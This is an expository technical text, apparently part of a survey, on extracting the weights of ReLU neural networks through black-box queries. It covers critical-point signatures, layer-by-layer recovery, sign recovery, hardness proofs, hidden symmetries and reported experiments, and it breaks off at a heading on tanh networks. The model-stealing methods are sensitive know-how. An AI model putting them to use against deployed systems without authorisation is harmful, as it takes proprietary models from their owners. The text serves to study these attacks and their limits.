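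## Deeper ReLU networks: recovering one layer at a time

When a network has several hidden layers, the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. The attacker still chooses what goes into the first layer, but not what reaches the later ones. The output nevertheless remains piecewise linear. Take a network with two inputs, a first layer

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and a second layer whose two units feed the output:

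f(x) = 3·ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 2) − ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 2).

At (1, 2), x₁ − x₂ is negative, so h₂ = 0. The other three units are on. Close to this point no unit switches, so each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero, and

f(x) = 3(x₁ + x₂ − 2) − (x₁ + x₂ + 2) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 8.

The same substitution works for any number of layers. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices, with one row per unit, then near any point where no unit is exactly at zero

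f(x) = W₃M₂W₂M₁W₁x + β,

where the constant β collects the biases. M₁ and M₂ are masks, diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by a mask strikes out the weights of the inactive units. At (1, 2), M₁ strikes out the second row of W₁, and the product of the five matrices is (2, 2), the gradient there. Each extra layer adds one more mask and one more weight matrix.

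When a unit switches on or off, one entry of one mask changes and the gradient jumps. For a first-layer unit, the jump is a multiple of the unit's incoming weights, as in a network with a single hidden layer, and the later layers affect only the scale factor. For a deeper unit, the jump mixes the unit's weights with those of the active units in earlier layers, and the attacker has to separate them.

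Papers usually describe an architecture by its layer widths. For example, a 40-20-10-10-1 network has 40 inputs, three hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 units, and one output.

### Boundaries that bend

A first-layer unit switches along a straight line, or a hyperplane if there are more than two inputs. The boundary of a deeper unit has bends. In the example, the first unit of the second layer switches where h₁ + 2h₂ = 2, which is a different line depending on which first-layer units are on:

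| First-layer units that are on | Boundary |
|---|---|
| first only | x₁ + x₂ = 2 |
| both | 3x₁ − x₂ = 2 |
| second only | x₁ − x₂ = 1 |

The three pieces join at (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), where the boundary crosses the lines on which the first-layer units switch.

Rolnick and Körding proved that, for all networks except a set of probability zero, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If two boundaries cross and one of them bends, the bent one belongs to the later layer. If neither bends, the two units are in the same layer. A complete map of the boundaries is therefore enough to determine the number of layers and the number of units in each.

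The bends also determine the second-layer unit's weights. In the example, the vector (3, −1) is perpendicular to the middle piece of the boundary. Across the line x₁ = x₂, where the second first-layer unit is off, the perpendicular is a multiple of (1, 1). The contribution lost when that unit switches off must be a multiple of its own weights, (1, −1). The only way to combine these multiples into (3, −1) is 1·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1), so the second-layer unit has weights 1 and 2, up to a common factor.

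The proof requires that the function bend all along every boundary and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross, since the weight between them can be recovered only at a crossing. Rolnick and Körding also wrote an algorithm that finds the boundaries by querying the network. It fits a hyperplane to the boundary at each critical point, then tests distant points on the same hyperplane. If the function bends at all of them, the hyperplane belongs to the first layer. For later layers, the algorithm follows each boundary from crossing to crossing. The theory covers any depth, but in their experiments they recovered only the first layer of networks with two to four hidden layers, plus most of the second layer in those with two.

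### Peeling off the first layer

Carlini and colleagues made the approach far more precise and used far fewer queries. Their attack recovers the first layer, including its signs, and can then compute that layer's outputs. It treats those outputs as the inputs to a network with one fewer hidden layer and repeats the process. Once it has recovered every hidden layer, only the output layer remains, which is a linear model.

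A search along random lines finds critical points from all layers without showing which layer each belongs to. To identify the first-layer points, the attacker computes a signature for every critical point as if it belonged to the first layer, then looks for signatures that repeat. In the example, (0.75, −0.75) and (−1, 1) are both critical points of the first unit. The gradient jumps by (2, 2) at the first point and by (−1, −1) at the second, because different second-layer units are on, but both jumps give the signature (1, 1). A critical point of a second-layer unit, such as (0.8, 0.4), gives (1, −1/3). Elsewhere on that unit's boundary, different first-layer units are on, so the signature changes.

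When the first layer has only two units, two points on a deeper boundary often have the same first-layer units on, so they share a signature by accident. This is much rarer with dozens of units, and Carlini and colleagues relied on that rarity to treat a repeated signature as identifying a first-layer unit. The attacker needs at least two critical points for each first-layer unit. If each critical point were equally likely to come from any of the network's N units, collecting them would take somewhat more than N log N points.

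Once the first layer is recovered, the attacker can discard critical points of recovered units without a query, by computing whether any of those units is at zero there. Points from layers beyond the target layer are harder to exclude. In one test, the attacker computes where a point's boundary should next bend if only known units can bend it, then checks whether the boundary runs straight until there. If it bends earlier, an unknown unit caused the bend, so the point belongs to a layer deeper than the target.

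### A small linear system for each critical point

The attacker can find each first-layer weight by changing one input at a time and observing the effect. The inputs to the second layer are the first layer's outputs, h₁ and h₂, which the attacker cannot set directly. Changing x usually changes both at once, and neither can be negative.

The remedy is to make several small changes in different directions, compute how each one moves the hidden values, and solve for the weights. At (0.8, 0.4) both first-layer units are on. Raising x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, while raising x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂. The gradient jumps there by 9 along x₁ and by −3 along x₂, so

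w₁ + w₂ = 9, w₁ − w₂ = −3.

The solution is w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 6, so the signature is (1, 2). At the critical point, the hidden values are 1.2 and 0.4 and the unit's input is zero, so its bias at the same scale is −(1.2 + 2·0.4) = −2. With more units, Carlini and colleagues sample random directions and solve the larger system by least squares.

### Merging partial signatures

At (0.5, 1.5), another critical point of the same unit, h₂ is zero and stays zero under any small change in the input, so the equations there contain w₁ but not w₂. In a typical network, about half the units in a layer are off at any given input, so one critical point gives only about half of a deeper unit's weights.

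Liu and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a unit that has five incoming weights. One critical point gives (a, b, 0, d, 0) and another gives (a, b, 0, 0, e), each multiplied by its own unknown factor. A zero here marks an unknown weight. If the ratio between the first two entries is the same in both vectors, the attacker rescales one vector to match the other and merges them into (a, b, 0, d, e). For example, (1, 2, 0, −3, 0) and (−2, −4, 0, 0, 5) have the same ratio between their first two entries. Dividing the second by −2 gives (1, 2, 0, 0, −2.5), so the merged signature is (1, 2, 0, −3, −2.5).

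Merging also sorts the critical points by unit, because partial signatures from different units almost never have proportional entries. The comparison needs at least two shared entries, since rescaling can always make a single entry match. Rounding errors prevent exact matches, so Carlini and colleagues link two partial signatures when enough of their entries agree to within 10⁻⁵ and treat each linked cluster as one unit. When rescaling, they avoid dividing by a weight close to zero, because its large relative error would spread to all the other entries.

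The third weight in the example is still missing. More random critical points may supply it, but the attacker can also search for it by following the unit's boundary until the missing unit in the previous layer switches on:

1. From a critical point, move along the boundary to the place where some unit in the recovered layers switches. The attacker can compute this place without queries.
2. The boundary bends there. To find its new direction, search the sides of a small square around the bend. The sides cross the two boundaries at four points, two for each unit.
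3. Double the square until a further boundary cuts it, and continue from the crossing on the far side of the bend.

When a network has many inputs, the boundary extends in many directions. At each step, Carlini and colleagues use the recovered layers to test 1,000 random directions and take the one that brings the missing unit closest to switching. This required several orders of magnitude fewer queries than following the boundary at random.

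### Precision before the next layer

Each layer is recovered using the layers before it, so errors grow from one layer to the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about one part in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, enough to make the third unrecoverable. They therefore refine each layer before recovering the next, using the same method as for a single hidden layer but with hidden values instead of inputs in the equations.

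### Sign recovery by trying every combination

The attacker has to determine the sign of every unit in a layer before computing the layer's outputs, because a unit with the wrong sign would output a nonzero value for inputs where it should output zero.

The most general method of Carlini and colleagues collects critical points of one unit in the next layer and tries every combination of signs for the preceding layer's units. With the correct signs, some weights w and bias b satisfy w·h + b = 0 at all of these points, where h is the vector of hidden values. In the example, the points (0.5, 1.5), (0.8, 0.4) and (0, −1) lie on the boundary of the first second-layer unit. The correct signs give hidden values (2, 0), (1.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and w = (1, 2) with b = −2 solves all three equations. If the attacker reverses the sign of the first unit, the hidden values become (0, 0), (0, 0.4) and (1,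 1). The three equations then give b = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0 in turn, so no unit with nonzero weights fits. The other two wrong combinations fail in the same way.

The test works only if each unit in the layer is on at some of the collected points and off at others. As in the single-layer attack, the number of combinations doubles with each unit, so a layer of 256 units has about 10⁷⁷.

### One system for the whole layer

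If a layer is narrow compared with those before it, linear algebra can determine its units' signs without the search. Carlini and colleagues repeat the sign test from the single-layer attack, solving a separate linear system for each unit to find an input change that affects only that unit in its layer. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to determine all the signs of a layer from one system.

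The unknowns are the effects c₁, c₂, … that the units in the layer have on the output near some input x. A unit that is off has no effect, so its c is zero. Suppose that in the example the attacker has found the first-layer signatures (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the second with the wrong sign. At x = (1, 2), the values computed from these signatures are 3 and 1. Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes them by 0.1 and −0.1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 changes both by 0.1. The output rises by 0.2 each time, so

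c₁ − c₂ = 2, c₁ + c₂ = 2,

which gives c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0. The second unit is off although its computed value is positive, and the attacker reverses its sign. A layer of n units takes n + 1 queries.

The method needs as many independent equations as the layer has units, so the attacker must move the layer's values in that many independent directions. In the example, this fails for the second layer at (1, 2), where only h₁ is active. Every small input change there moves the second-layer values in the same proportion, so the two unknowns get only one independent equation. The method works at (2, 1), where both first-layer units are active. In general, if half the units in each layer are inactive, the next layer can be only about half as wide for the method to work. The first two hidden layers are an exception when the network does not widen there, because the attacker can usually find an input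 that activates the whole first layer.

### Nudging one unit

Most networks do not narrow so quickly. For these, Canales-Martínez and colleagues devised a statistical test called the neuron wiggle. At a critical point of the target unit, the attacker looks for a small change to the network's input that moves the layer's inputs as closely as possible along the unit's weight vector. This changes the target unit more than the other units in the layer, because their weights point in other directions. The attacker then tries both adding the change to the input and subtracting it. The target unit affects the output only on its active side, so the side where the output changes more is probably the active one.

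The other units add noise. Suppose the target unit contributes 5 on its active side and nothing on the opposite side, while the others contribute 2 and −2. The changes are then 7 and −2, and the larger in magnitude is on the active side. If the others contribute −3 and 3 instead, the changes are 2 and 3, and the test gives the wrong side. The test always succeeds when the target's contribution and the noise have the same direction on the active side. If their directions are opposite, the target's contribution must be more than twice as large as the noise.

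Later layers make each unit's effect vary with the input, so the test usually gives the wrong answer at only a minority of critical points. The attacker therefore repeats it at many critical points and takes a majority vote. Once the attacker has found a critical point, testing it takes three queries.

The test becomes gradually less reliable as the attacker can change the layer's inputs in fewer independent directions. Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that, with random weights, the signal is about as large as the noise when the attacker controls all n inputs, and √(r/n) times as large with only r independent directions, so half the directions leave about 70% of the signal. The test is also less reliable on very small layers, because the weights of different units are more likely to point in similar directions.

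The majority vote does not help in the last hidden layer, where each unit's effect on the output is the same at every input. The vote would give the wrong sign for a unit with a small outgoing weight, however often the attacker repeated it. But the constant effects let the attacker set up another linear system. The attacker measures each unit's outgoing weight from the size of a bend, computes what the unit would contribute with either sign, and solves for the combination of signs that reproduces the outputs.

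### An exact result for two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot proved that a large class of networks with two hidden layers can be recovered exactly in polynomial time. They call these three-layer networks because they count the linear output as a layer. Carlini and colleagues, like Rolnick and Körding, count only hidden layers.

Their algorithm collects all the hyperplanes it meets along one axis. It assigns a hyperplane to the first layer only if the function still bends at it on the far side of every other hyperplane in the list. It finds each first-layer unit's sign by moving the input in a direction that affects only that unit. It can then find an input that produces any chosen non-negative hidden values, so it can query the second layer as a separate one-hidden-layer network and recover it with their method for such networks.

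The proof assumes exact arithmetic and three properties of the network:

- The weights contain no unlucky coincidences, such as two units with the same boundary. Adding a random number between −2^(−d) and 2^(−d) to every weight, where d is the number of inputs, is almost certain to ensure this.
- The first layer has at most d units. Otherwise the attacker could not set the hidden values freely.
- Changing any single output of the first layer always changes the output of the network. In the example, raising h₁ changes the output at a rate of 2, 3 or −1, depending on which second-layer units are on, and never at a rate of 0. Without the last unit, the output would be constant wherever h₁ + 2h₂ is below 2, and the first-layer boundaries would vanish there.

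Most networks have the third property if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first, for example 350 units after a first layer of 100. A second layer this wide rules out solving one system for all its signs, but the attacker doesn't need those signs here, because a wrong one changes the output only by a linear term. The argument does not extend to a third hidden layer, because the second layer's 350 outputs depend on only 100 numbers and an attacker could not set them freely. Daniely and Granot call their work mostly theoretical and consider networks of this depth too shallow for practical use.

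### The networks of 2020

Carlini and colleagues tested the complete attack, signs included, on four networks with more than one hidden layer. On two of them they also ran the 2019 method of Rolnick and Körding:

| Architecture | Queries, 2019 | Worst-case error, 2019 | Queries, 2020 | Worst-case error, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 4.2 million | 0.09 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 34 million | failed | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
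| 40-20-10-10-1 | – | – | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | – | – | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The older method failed ten times in a row on the second network. The newer one recovered all four networks, to within a ten-millionth on every input considered. But the networks are tiny. The largest has 4,020 weights, compared with about 100,000 in the largest single-layer network extracted. Its layers also halve in width at each step, which suits the fast methods of sign recovery. The 10-20-20-1 network widens instead, so it needs the search through a million combinations, and doubling its width would raise that number to a trillion.

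### Signs in a network of 1.2 million parameters

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle for a much larger network, which sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1,249,802 parameters. Its accuracy of 52% is normal for fully connected ReLU networks on this task, although other architectures do far better.

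They solved one system of equations for each of the first two layers, using 257 queries and about 16 seconds per layer. The last hidden layer has its own method, which took about three minutes. For the five layers in between, they used the statistical test with 200 critical points per unit. The attacker could move the values entering these layers in only about 70 to 80 independent directions out of 256, which they estimate leaves a little over half the signal. The test still got 1,277 of the 1,280 signs right. It took about four minutes per unit, and in some layers most of that time went to finding critical points. The units in a layer can be tested in parallel, and on 256 processor cores all eight layers took about half an hour. The older method would have had to search 2^256 combinations for each layer.

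The vote was close for all three wrong signs. For one of them, 105 critical points indicated the wrong sign and 95 the right one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected more critical points to correct such errors. According to Liu and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues later tested smaller networks and found many units for which extra points did not help.

The experiment also started from known signatures. Canales-Martínez and colleagues took each hidden unit's weights, up to a common factor, from the target model itself and recovered only the sign of that factor for each of the 2,048 units. Their result shows that sign recovery no longer takes exponential time, but they did not extract the 1.2 million parameters from queries alone, which would also require recovering the signatures of all eight layers. The largest deep network for which anyone had recovered both signatures and signs was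 still far smaller.

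## Why exact recovery breaks down with depth

An attacker can recover a linear model with d inputs using d + 1 well-chosen queries, a number known in advance. No such number exists for networks with two or more hidden layers. Part of the function may occupy a region too small to find, and some parameters may have no effect on any output. These obstacles would defeat any attack. The layer-by-layer method also yields too few independent equations, misidentifies later layers as the current one, and loses accuracy as it proceeds. Researchers have partly overcome these method-specific problems since 2025.

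### A region too small to find

Take a network that computes

f(x) = ReLU(1 − K·(|x₁ − s₁| + … + |x_d − s_d|)),

where s is a secret point in the unit cube. Each absolute value takes two first-layer units, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and the outer ReLU is a single unit in the second layer. The output is 1 at s and falls to zero where the distances add up to 1/K. Beyond that it is zero everywhere.

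The nonzero region is a d-dimensional diamond with volume (2/K)^d/d!. For d = 20 and K = 10, the network has only 41 hidden units, and the diamond fills about 4.3 × 10⁻³³ of the unit cube if it lies wholly inside it. An attacker making a billion random queries a second since the Big Bang would have had about two chances in a million of hitting the diamond.

Choosing each query after seeing the last answer does not help the attacker get a first hit. Until then every answer is zero, so the attacker learns only that s is not close to the points already tried. If s is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, each query has a chance of at most 4.3 × 10⁻³³ of hitting, however the attacker chooses it. After one hit, the attacker could use the slopes around that input to find s.

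This example requires the second hidden layer. With one hidden layer and more than one input, a unit's bend runs along a hyperplane. The narrow bump in the earlier hard single-layer example would become a slab that crosses the whole input space, and an attacker who knows its width δ can find it with about 1/δ queries. The diamond is bounded in every direction, and adding a 21st feature would shrink the fraction of the cube it fills by another factor of 105.

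The networks that return zero on all but one input in p^k work in the same way. Jagielski and colleagues also constructed a network whose nonzero outputs may be hard to find even for someone who holds the weights. Its inputs are zeros and ones, v is a list of whole numbers, and T is a whole number:

g(x) = ReLU(v·x − T + ½) + ReLU(v·x − T − ½) − 2·ReLU(v·x − T).

This is ½ when v·x = T and zero for every other permitted input. Deciding whether g is ever nonzero therefore means deciding whether some of the numbers in v add up to T, which is the subset-sum problem again.

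Daniely and Granot's polynomial-time algorithm for two hidden layers is consistent with this, because their proof requires that any change in a first-layer output changes the network's output, and outside the diamond no such change has any effect.

### Networks with a secret key

A copy that always returned zero would miss the diamond but be right on practically every input. For deeper networks, even a rough copy can be infeasible to learn. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, using pseudorandom functions from cryptography. Such a function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell its outputs from coin flips.

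A ReLU network can compute a pseudorandom function of a string of bits. An attacker, however, can also send real numbers between and beyond the bits, and the proof has to make those queries useless. It does so in three steps:

1. A steep but continuous step function converts each input to 0 or 1, except in a narrow band around zero, where it gives something in between.
2. A separate part of the network computes a penalty, which is large whenever some input lies in its band. The penalty does not depend on the key.
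3. The network returns ReLU(value of the pseudorandom function − penalty), which is zero inside the bands.

Someone who can query only the original function, on bits, can now compute the network's output for any real-valued input. The network's many critical points therefore reveal nothing about the key beyond what those queries on bits reveal. An efficient extraction method would thus predict a pseudorandom function, which is impossible by definition.

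The result depends on one of two unproved assumptions. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, on which some public-key encryption rests, it holds for networks with six hidden layers. Under the learning with errors assumption, which says that nobody can efficiently solve certain systems of linear equations with small errors in them, it holds for some fixed number of layers. Under either assumption, no polynomial-time attacker can always bring the average squared error on Gaussian inputs down to a small constant, 1/16 in the formal statement. The obstacle is computing time rather than lack of information, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key and keep one that fits the answers.

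The algorithm that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 approximates any network with one hidden layer in polynomial time. It remained open whether attackers who choose their inputs can do the same for networks with two to five hidden layers. The answer seems to depend on how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, an old question in complexity theory. The two-hidden-layer results in the paper's title cover weaker attackers, who see only random examples or only noisy averages over examples.

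A problem that is hard for methods that use averages may still be easy to solve with equations. One of the proofs builds a network around a parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in a secret set are 1. A learner restricted to noisy averages needs exponentially many of them to identify the set, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, finds it from roughly as many clean examples as there are bits. The paper points this out and gives a second proof that avoids this weakness. Jagielski and colleagues cite a theorem by Das and colleagues that the number of samples needed to learn random networks grows exponentially with depth. That theorem also covers only methods based on averages, which include gradient descent but not the exact attacks.

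Deep networks that compute a cipher or return zero almost everywhere rule out a guarantee of exact recovery for all deep networks. But people don't normally train networks to do either, and these constructions don't show that any particular trained network is safe from extraction.

### Parameters that no answer depends on

Even an attacker who had the output for every possible input might not be able to determine the weights. Besides reordering and rescaling, some networks have further freedoms, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call hidden symmetries. They describe four causes, and each can occur in a network with a single input x:

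| Cause | Example | What the outputs leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A unit never switches on | ReLU(−w·ReLU(x) − 1) | Every w ≥ 0 gives zero |
| Two connected units are never on together | ReLU(ReLU(−x) − w·ReLU(x) − 1) | Every w ≥ 0 gives the same function |
| A later unit is off wherever an earlier one bends | ReLU(3 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − t)) | Every t ≥ 3 gives the same function |
| The earlier outputs vary in too few directions | ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 5) | ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 6) is the same function |

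In the last example, the outer unit is on only when x is above 3. Both inner units are on there and their outputs always differ by exactly 1, so weight can shift from one to the other without changing the network's output if the bias changes to compensate.

To find out how common such freedoms are, Grigsby and colleagues measured the functional dimension of random networks, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters change the function. They computed the derivative of the output with respect to each parameter at many inputs, then took the rank of the matrix of these derivatives. The rank can be at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one free scale factor. For a network with 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of eight units and one output, the limit is 6,793 − 64 = 6,729.

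They drew 5,000 networks for each architecture, with as many inputs as units in each hidden layer. The table gives the share that reached the limit:

| Inputs and units per layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The true shares may be somewhat higher, since a finite sample of inputs can miss a rare effect. The networks were also untrained. Widening the hidden layers increased the share only when the number of inputs grew with them. When the number of inputs stayed at five, widening the layers slightly reduced the share.

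Uniqueness is still possible in deep networks, however. Phuong and Lampert proved that networks without hidden symmetries exist when the layers never widen, and Grigsby and colleagues proved the same when no layer is narrower than the input. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extended this to every architecture with at least two inputs and two units in each hidden layer. The proof gives an open set of such networks, so a small enough change to the weights of any of them leaves the parameters identifiable.

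They also found an open set of networks with the opposite property. The parameters of these networks can vary continuously without changing the function they compute, even though no network with fewer units in some layer, and no more in any other, can compute the same function. Removing spare units therefore does not always make the remaining weights unique.

This obstacle rules out recovering all the original weights, even in principle. It doesn't prevent a functionally equivalent copy, because a parameter that affects no output cannot make the copy wrong. But it does distort the usual measure of success, so Liu and colleagues count only effective weights, those connecting two units that some permitted input activates together. They allowed inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. In two networks with eight layers of eight units, 98 and 104 weights were not effective, each more than the 64 weights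 in a full hidden layer.

### Too few equations

The equations for a deeper unit's weights are independent only to the extent that the active units in the previous layer can vary independently. Any input reaches those units only after passing through all the earlier layers.

Suppose two units are active in the first layer, with outputs a and b, and three in the second, with outputs a + b, a − b and 2a + b. A third-layer unit with weights (1, 2, 1) receives

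(a + b) + 2(a − b) + (2a + b) = 5a.

A unit with weights (4, 3, −1) also receives 5a. The system has three unknowns but rank 2, and more queries near the same point will not raise the rank.

In general, the rank is at most the smallest number of active units in any earlier layer. Liu and colleagues estimate how often this causes a failure. Let P be the probability that an earlier layer has at least as many active units as the layer just before the target. For a unit in layer i, the probability of failure is then

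1 − P^(i−1).

If P = 0.6, this is about 78% for layer 4 and 97% for layer 8. The exponent should be i − 2, because the layer just before the target cannot have fewer active units than itself. That lowers the figures to 64% and 95%, and means layer 2 never fails in this way. Both versions assume the layers are independent, which they are not. The problem was worse in a digit classifier with eight layers of eight units, where only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 gave a unique solution, and even fewer did in deeper layers. The original attack produced wrong signatures from the rest.

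Liu and colleagues fixed this by combining critical points. In the example, the answers near the first point are consistent with every weight vector in the plane spanned by (1, 2, 1) and (3, 1, −2), once the unknown scale is included. At another critical point of the same unit, different first-layer units are active, so the solutions lie in a different plane. The true weights lie in both planes, which pass through the origin and so meet in a single line, the signature.

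But any two such planes in three dimensions meet in a line, even if the critical points belong to different units. A match is evidence that the points share a unit only when the system has more equations than are needed to solve it. If the solution spaces have k and m surplus dimensions, Liu and colleagues require more than 1 + k + m units that are active at both points, so at least four when each space has one surplus dimension. This condition let them use at least 90% of the target layer's critical points in the same classifier. Combining three points at a time would admit more, but it would slow the attack considerably.

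The shortage of equations is thus mostly a limit of the method, since other regions supply the missing information. If no region supplies the information needed to recover a weight, the function does not determine that weight.

Changing the activation function can also preserve the rank. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so an inactive unit still passes on a weak signal. Biswas and colleagues prove that switching a unit to this weaker slope never lowers the rank, while switching off a ReLU can. Across eight runs on the largest of their synthetic networks, their procedure recovered no units in the deepest hidden layer with ReLU and 51 to 57 with Leaky ReLU.

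The comparison is biased towards Leaky ReLU, however. For ReLU, the program accepted a candidate if the system had a clear one-dimensional solution. For Leaky ReLU, it relaxed that test and kept candidates that were close enough to the true weights, which an attacker would not have. In both cases the program also read the true weights of the earlier layers. Leaky ReLU's advantage did not appear in every layer or architecture. Small slopes can also cause a loss of precision. If α is 0.01, a signal that passes through four inactive units shrinks by a factor of 100 million, which is about the limit of precision in 32-bit arithmetic.

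### Later layers that pass for the current one

The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues assigns repeated signatures to the current layer, because they considered accidental repeats from deeper units exceedingly unlikely. Liu and colleagues showed how such repeats happen. Suppose the attacker is working on the second layer and has found two critical points of a third-layer unit. If the same second-layer units are active at both points, the third-layer unit computes the same combination of first-layer outputs at both.

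For example, let the active second-layer units have weights (1, 1) and (3, −1), and let the third-layer unit add the first unit's output to twice the second's. Its combined weights are then (1, 1) + 2·(3, −1) = (7, −1) near both points. The attacker finds this signature twice and adds a nonexistent unit to the second layer.

The more layers lie beyond the current one, the more critical points come from them. Liu and colleagues filter these out in two rounds. First they apply the 2020 attack's test for bends caused by unknown units, checking about 100 places for each critical point, and set aside the points that fail. Then they discard any group of matching signatures that is less than a tenth of the size of the largest group, or that too many known deeper points match.

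None of these tests is conclusive, and Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment. But the problem shrinks as networks get wider, because two critical points are less likely to have the same active units. In a network with sixteen layers of 256 units, Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points for layer 4 and obtained 189 groups of more than two points. Of these groups, 157 had at least 20 points. Only three groups came from other layers, and none of those had more than four points. In wide networks, the main difficulty is the time it takes to compare the solution spaces.

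### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Without refinement, the error in the 2020 attack grew about a hundredfold from the first layer to the second. Biswas and colleagues bound such growth for their form of the equations. Let ε measure the total error in the system of equations, and let δ be the system's smallest nonzero singular value, which is small when the equations are nearly dependent. Then the sine of the angle between the recovered and true weight vectors is at most 2ε/δ. With δ = 0.02, an error of 10⁻⁶ can grow to 10⁻⁴ in one layer.

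With exact arithmetic there would be no error to amplify, so this is an obstacle of method and equipment. Liu and colleagues removed two sources of it:

- **Uneven scales.** Each recovered unit has an arbitrary scale factor. If these factors differ widely, so do the columns of the next system, and small errors in it cause large errors in the solution. Rescaling every column to lie between −1 and 1 before solving made the partial signatures in one third layer about ten times as precise. The share of critical points that could be matched rose from 88.9% to 96.2%.
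- **Faint bends.** If the slopes on the two sides of a bend differ by only 0.001, an error of 10⁻⁹ in the height of one line moves the estimated critical point by 10⁻⁶. Using only sharp bends for the final refinement improved the precision of one first layer threefold.

The vector-output method that Abad and colleagues published in September 2026 also improves precision, but they say the ratios of outgoing weights it reveals do not directly strengthen an end-to-end attack, which recovers every layer from queries alone.

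### Eight layers from queries alone

Before these repairs, researchers had usually regarded sign recovery as the main difficulty. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues timed signature recovery and sign recovery on a range of networks and found that signature recovery was the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues report that, on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 units, the attack recovered the first three layers. In the fourth it had found 6 of the 16 units when Foerster and colleagues stopped it after 36 hours, and in the eighth it had found none, although they had supplied the correct earlier layers. Refining the weights took 33 times as long as finding the signatures, so they advised against it but acknowledged that a complete attack would need some substitute.

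Liu and colleagues first posted their repairs in June 2025 and published a major revision in February 2026. With the earlier layers supplied in the same way, they recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every deeper layer of this architecture. They then ran the whole attack on three networks from queries alone:

| Network | Hidden layers recovered | Queries | Time | Relative error at most | On this share of inputs |
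|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 inputs, eight layers of 8 units, 10 outputs | 8 | 930 million | 19.5 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 73% |
| 784 inputs, eight layers of 8 units, 1 output | 8 | 300 million | 1.8 hours | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 75% |
| 784 inputs, eight layers of 16 units, 1 output | 6 | – | – | – | – |

In the third network, the attack stopped at layer 7, where it found only 12 of the 16 signatures and was too imprecise to determine the signs. This did not happen at the same layer when the earlier layers were exact, so accumulated error is the likely cause. Liu and colleagues name rounding error as the main remaining limit on the complete attack.

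The first two copies contain more than 99% of the effective weights but are accurate on only about three quarters of the inputs. Nearly all the weights are in the first layer, where recovery is easiest, so the overall percentage is high even though weights are missing from deeper layers. In the first network, a single missing weight in layer 4 affects 23% of inputs.

More queries do not close every gap. Take

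f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x − 1) + w·ReLU(x)), with w > 0.

The outer unit's only critical point is x = −2, where the unit that w multiplies is off. An attack that recovers weights only at a unit's own critical points therefore never obtains an equation for w, even though w can be computed directly from f(1) = 1 + w. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. They found five in one of their networks with eight units per layer and eight in the other. When they doubled the number of critical points on the second network, again with the earlier layers supplied, the share of inputs unaffected by missing weights rose only from 74.1% to 74.8%. The example shows that this is a limit of the method, although in a deep network the later layers make the missing equation harder to isolate.

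Sign recovery also ran short of equations, because deeper layers rarely supply enough for the linear system that finds all the signs at once. The statistical vote is unreliable for some units, so Liu and colleagues combined the two methods. At a suitable input, they use the vote to choose the units most likely to be inactive and remove them from the system, since inactive units have no effect on the output. If a layer has 16 units and the system has rank 10, removing six is enough to solve for the rest. They also gather equations from neighbouring regions in which the later layers behave identically.

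On the 1.2-million-parameter network from the 2023 experiment, with a limited number of critical points, the vote alone got 15 signs wrong, while the combined method got none wrong. As in 2023, the researchers supplied the signatures.

The largest network in the table for which the attack recovered all eight hidden layers has 25,178 parameters, 24,584 of them in the first layer. The other seven hidden layers and the output layer have 594 in total. Jagielski and colleagues mention that by 2019 Google had trained a model with 340 million parameters, about 13,500 times as many as this network. Today's large language models have hundreds of billions, and most are not plain ReLU networks.

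## Smooth activations and other architectures

The attacks on ReLU networks compare the slopes on the two sides of the corner in the activation function. Many current language models use smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU instead. SiLU is the function z/(1 + e^(−z)), which follows ReLU closely far from zero but has a rounded bend in place of the corner. In the network

f(x) = 3·SiLU(2x − 4) + 1,

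the slope changes gradually from about 0 to about 6 as x passes 2. There is no critical point with a different slope on each side, and no region, however small, in which the function is exactly linear. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues named piecewise linearity as the only fundamental assumption of their attack.

A smooth function can still determine the parameters of the network that computes it. Charles Fefferman proved this for tanh networks in 1994, but his proof did not provide a way to compute the parameters from queries.

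### What a tanh network's outputs determine

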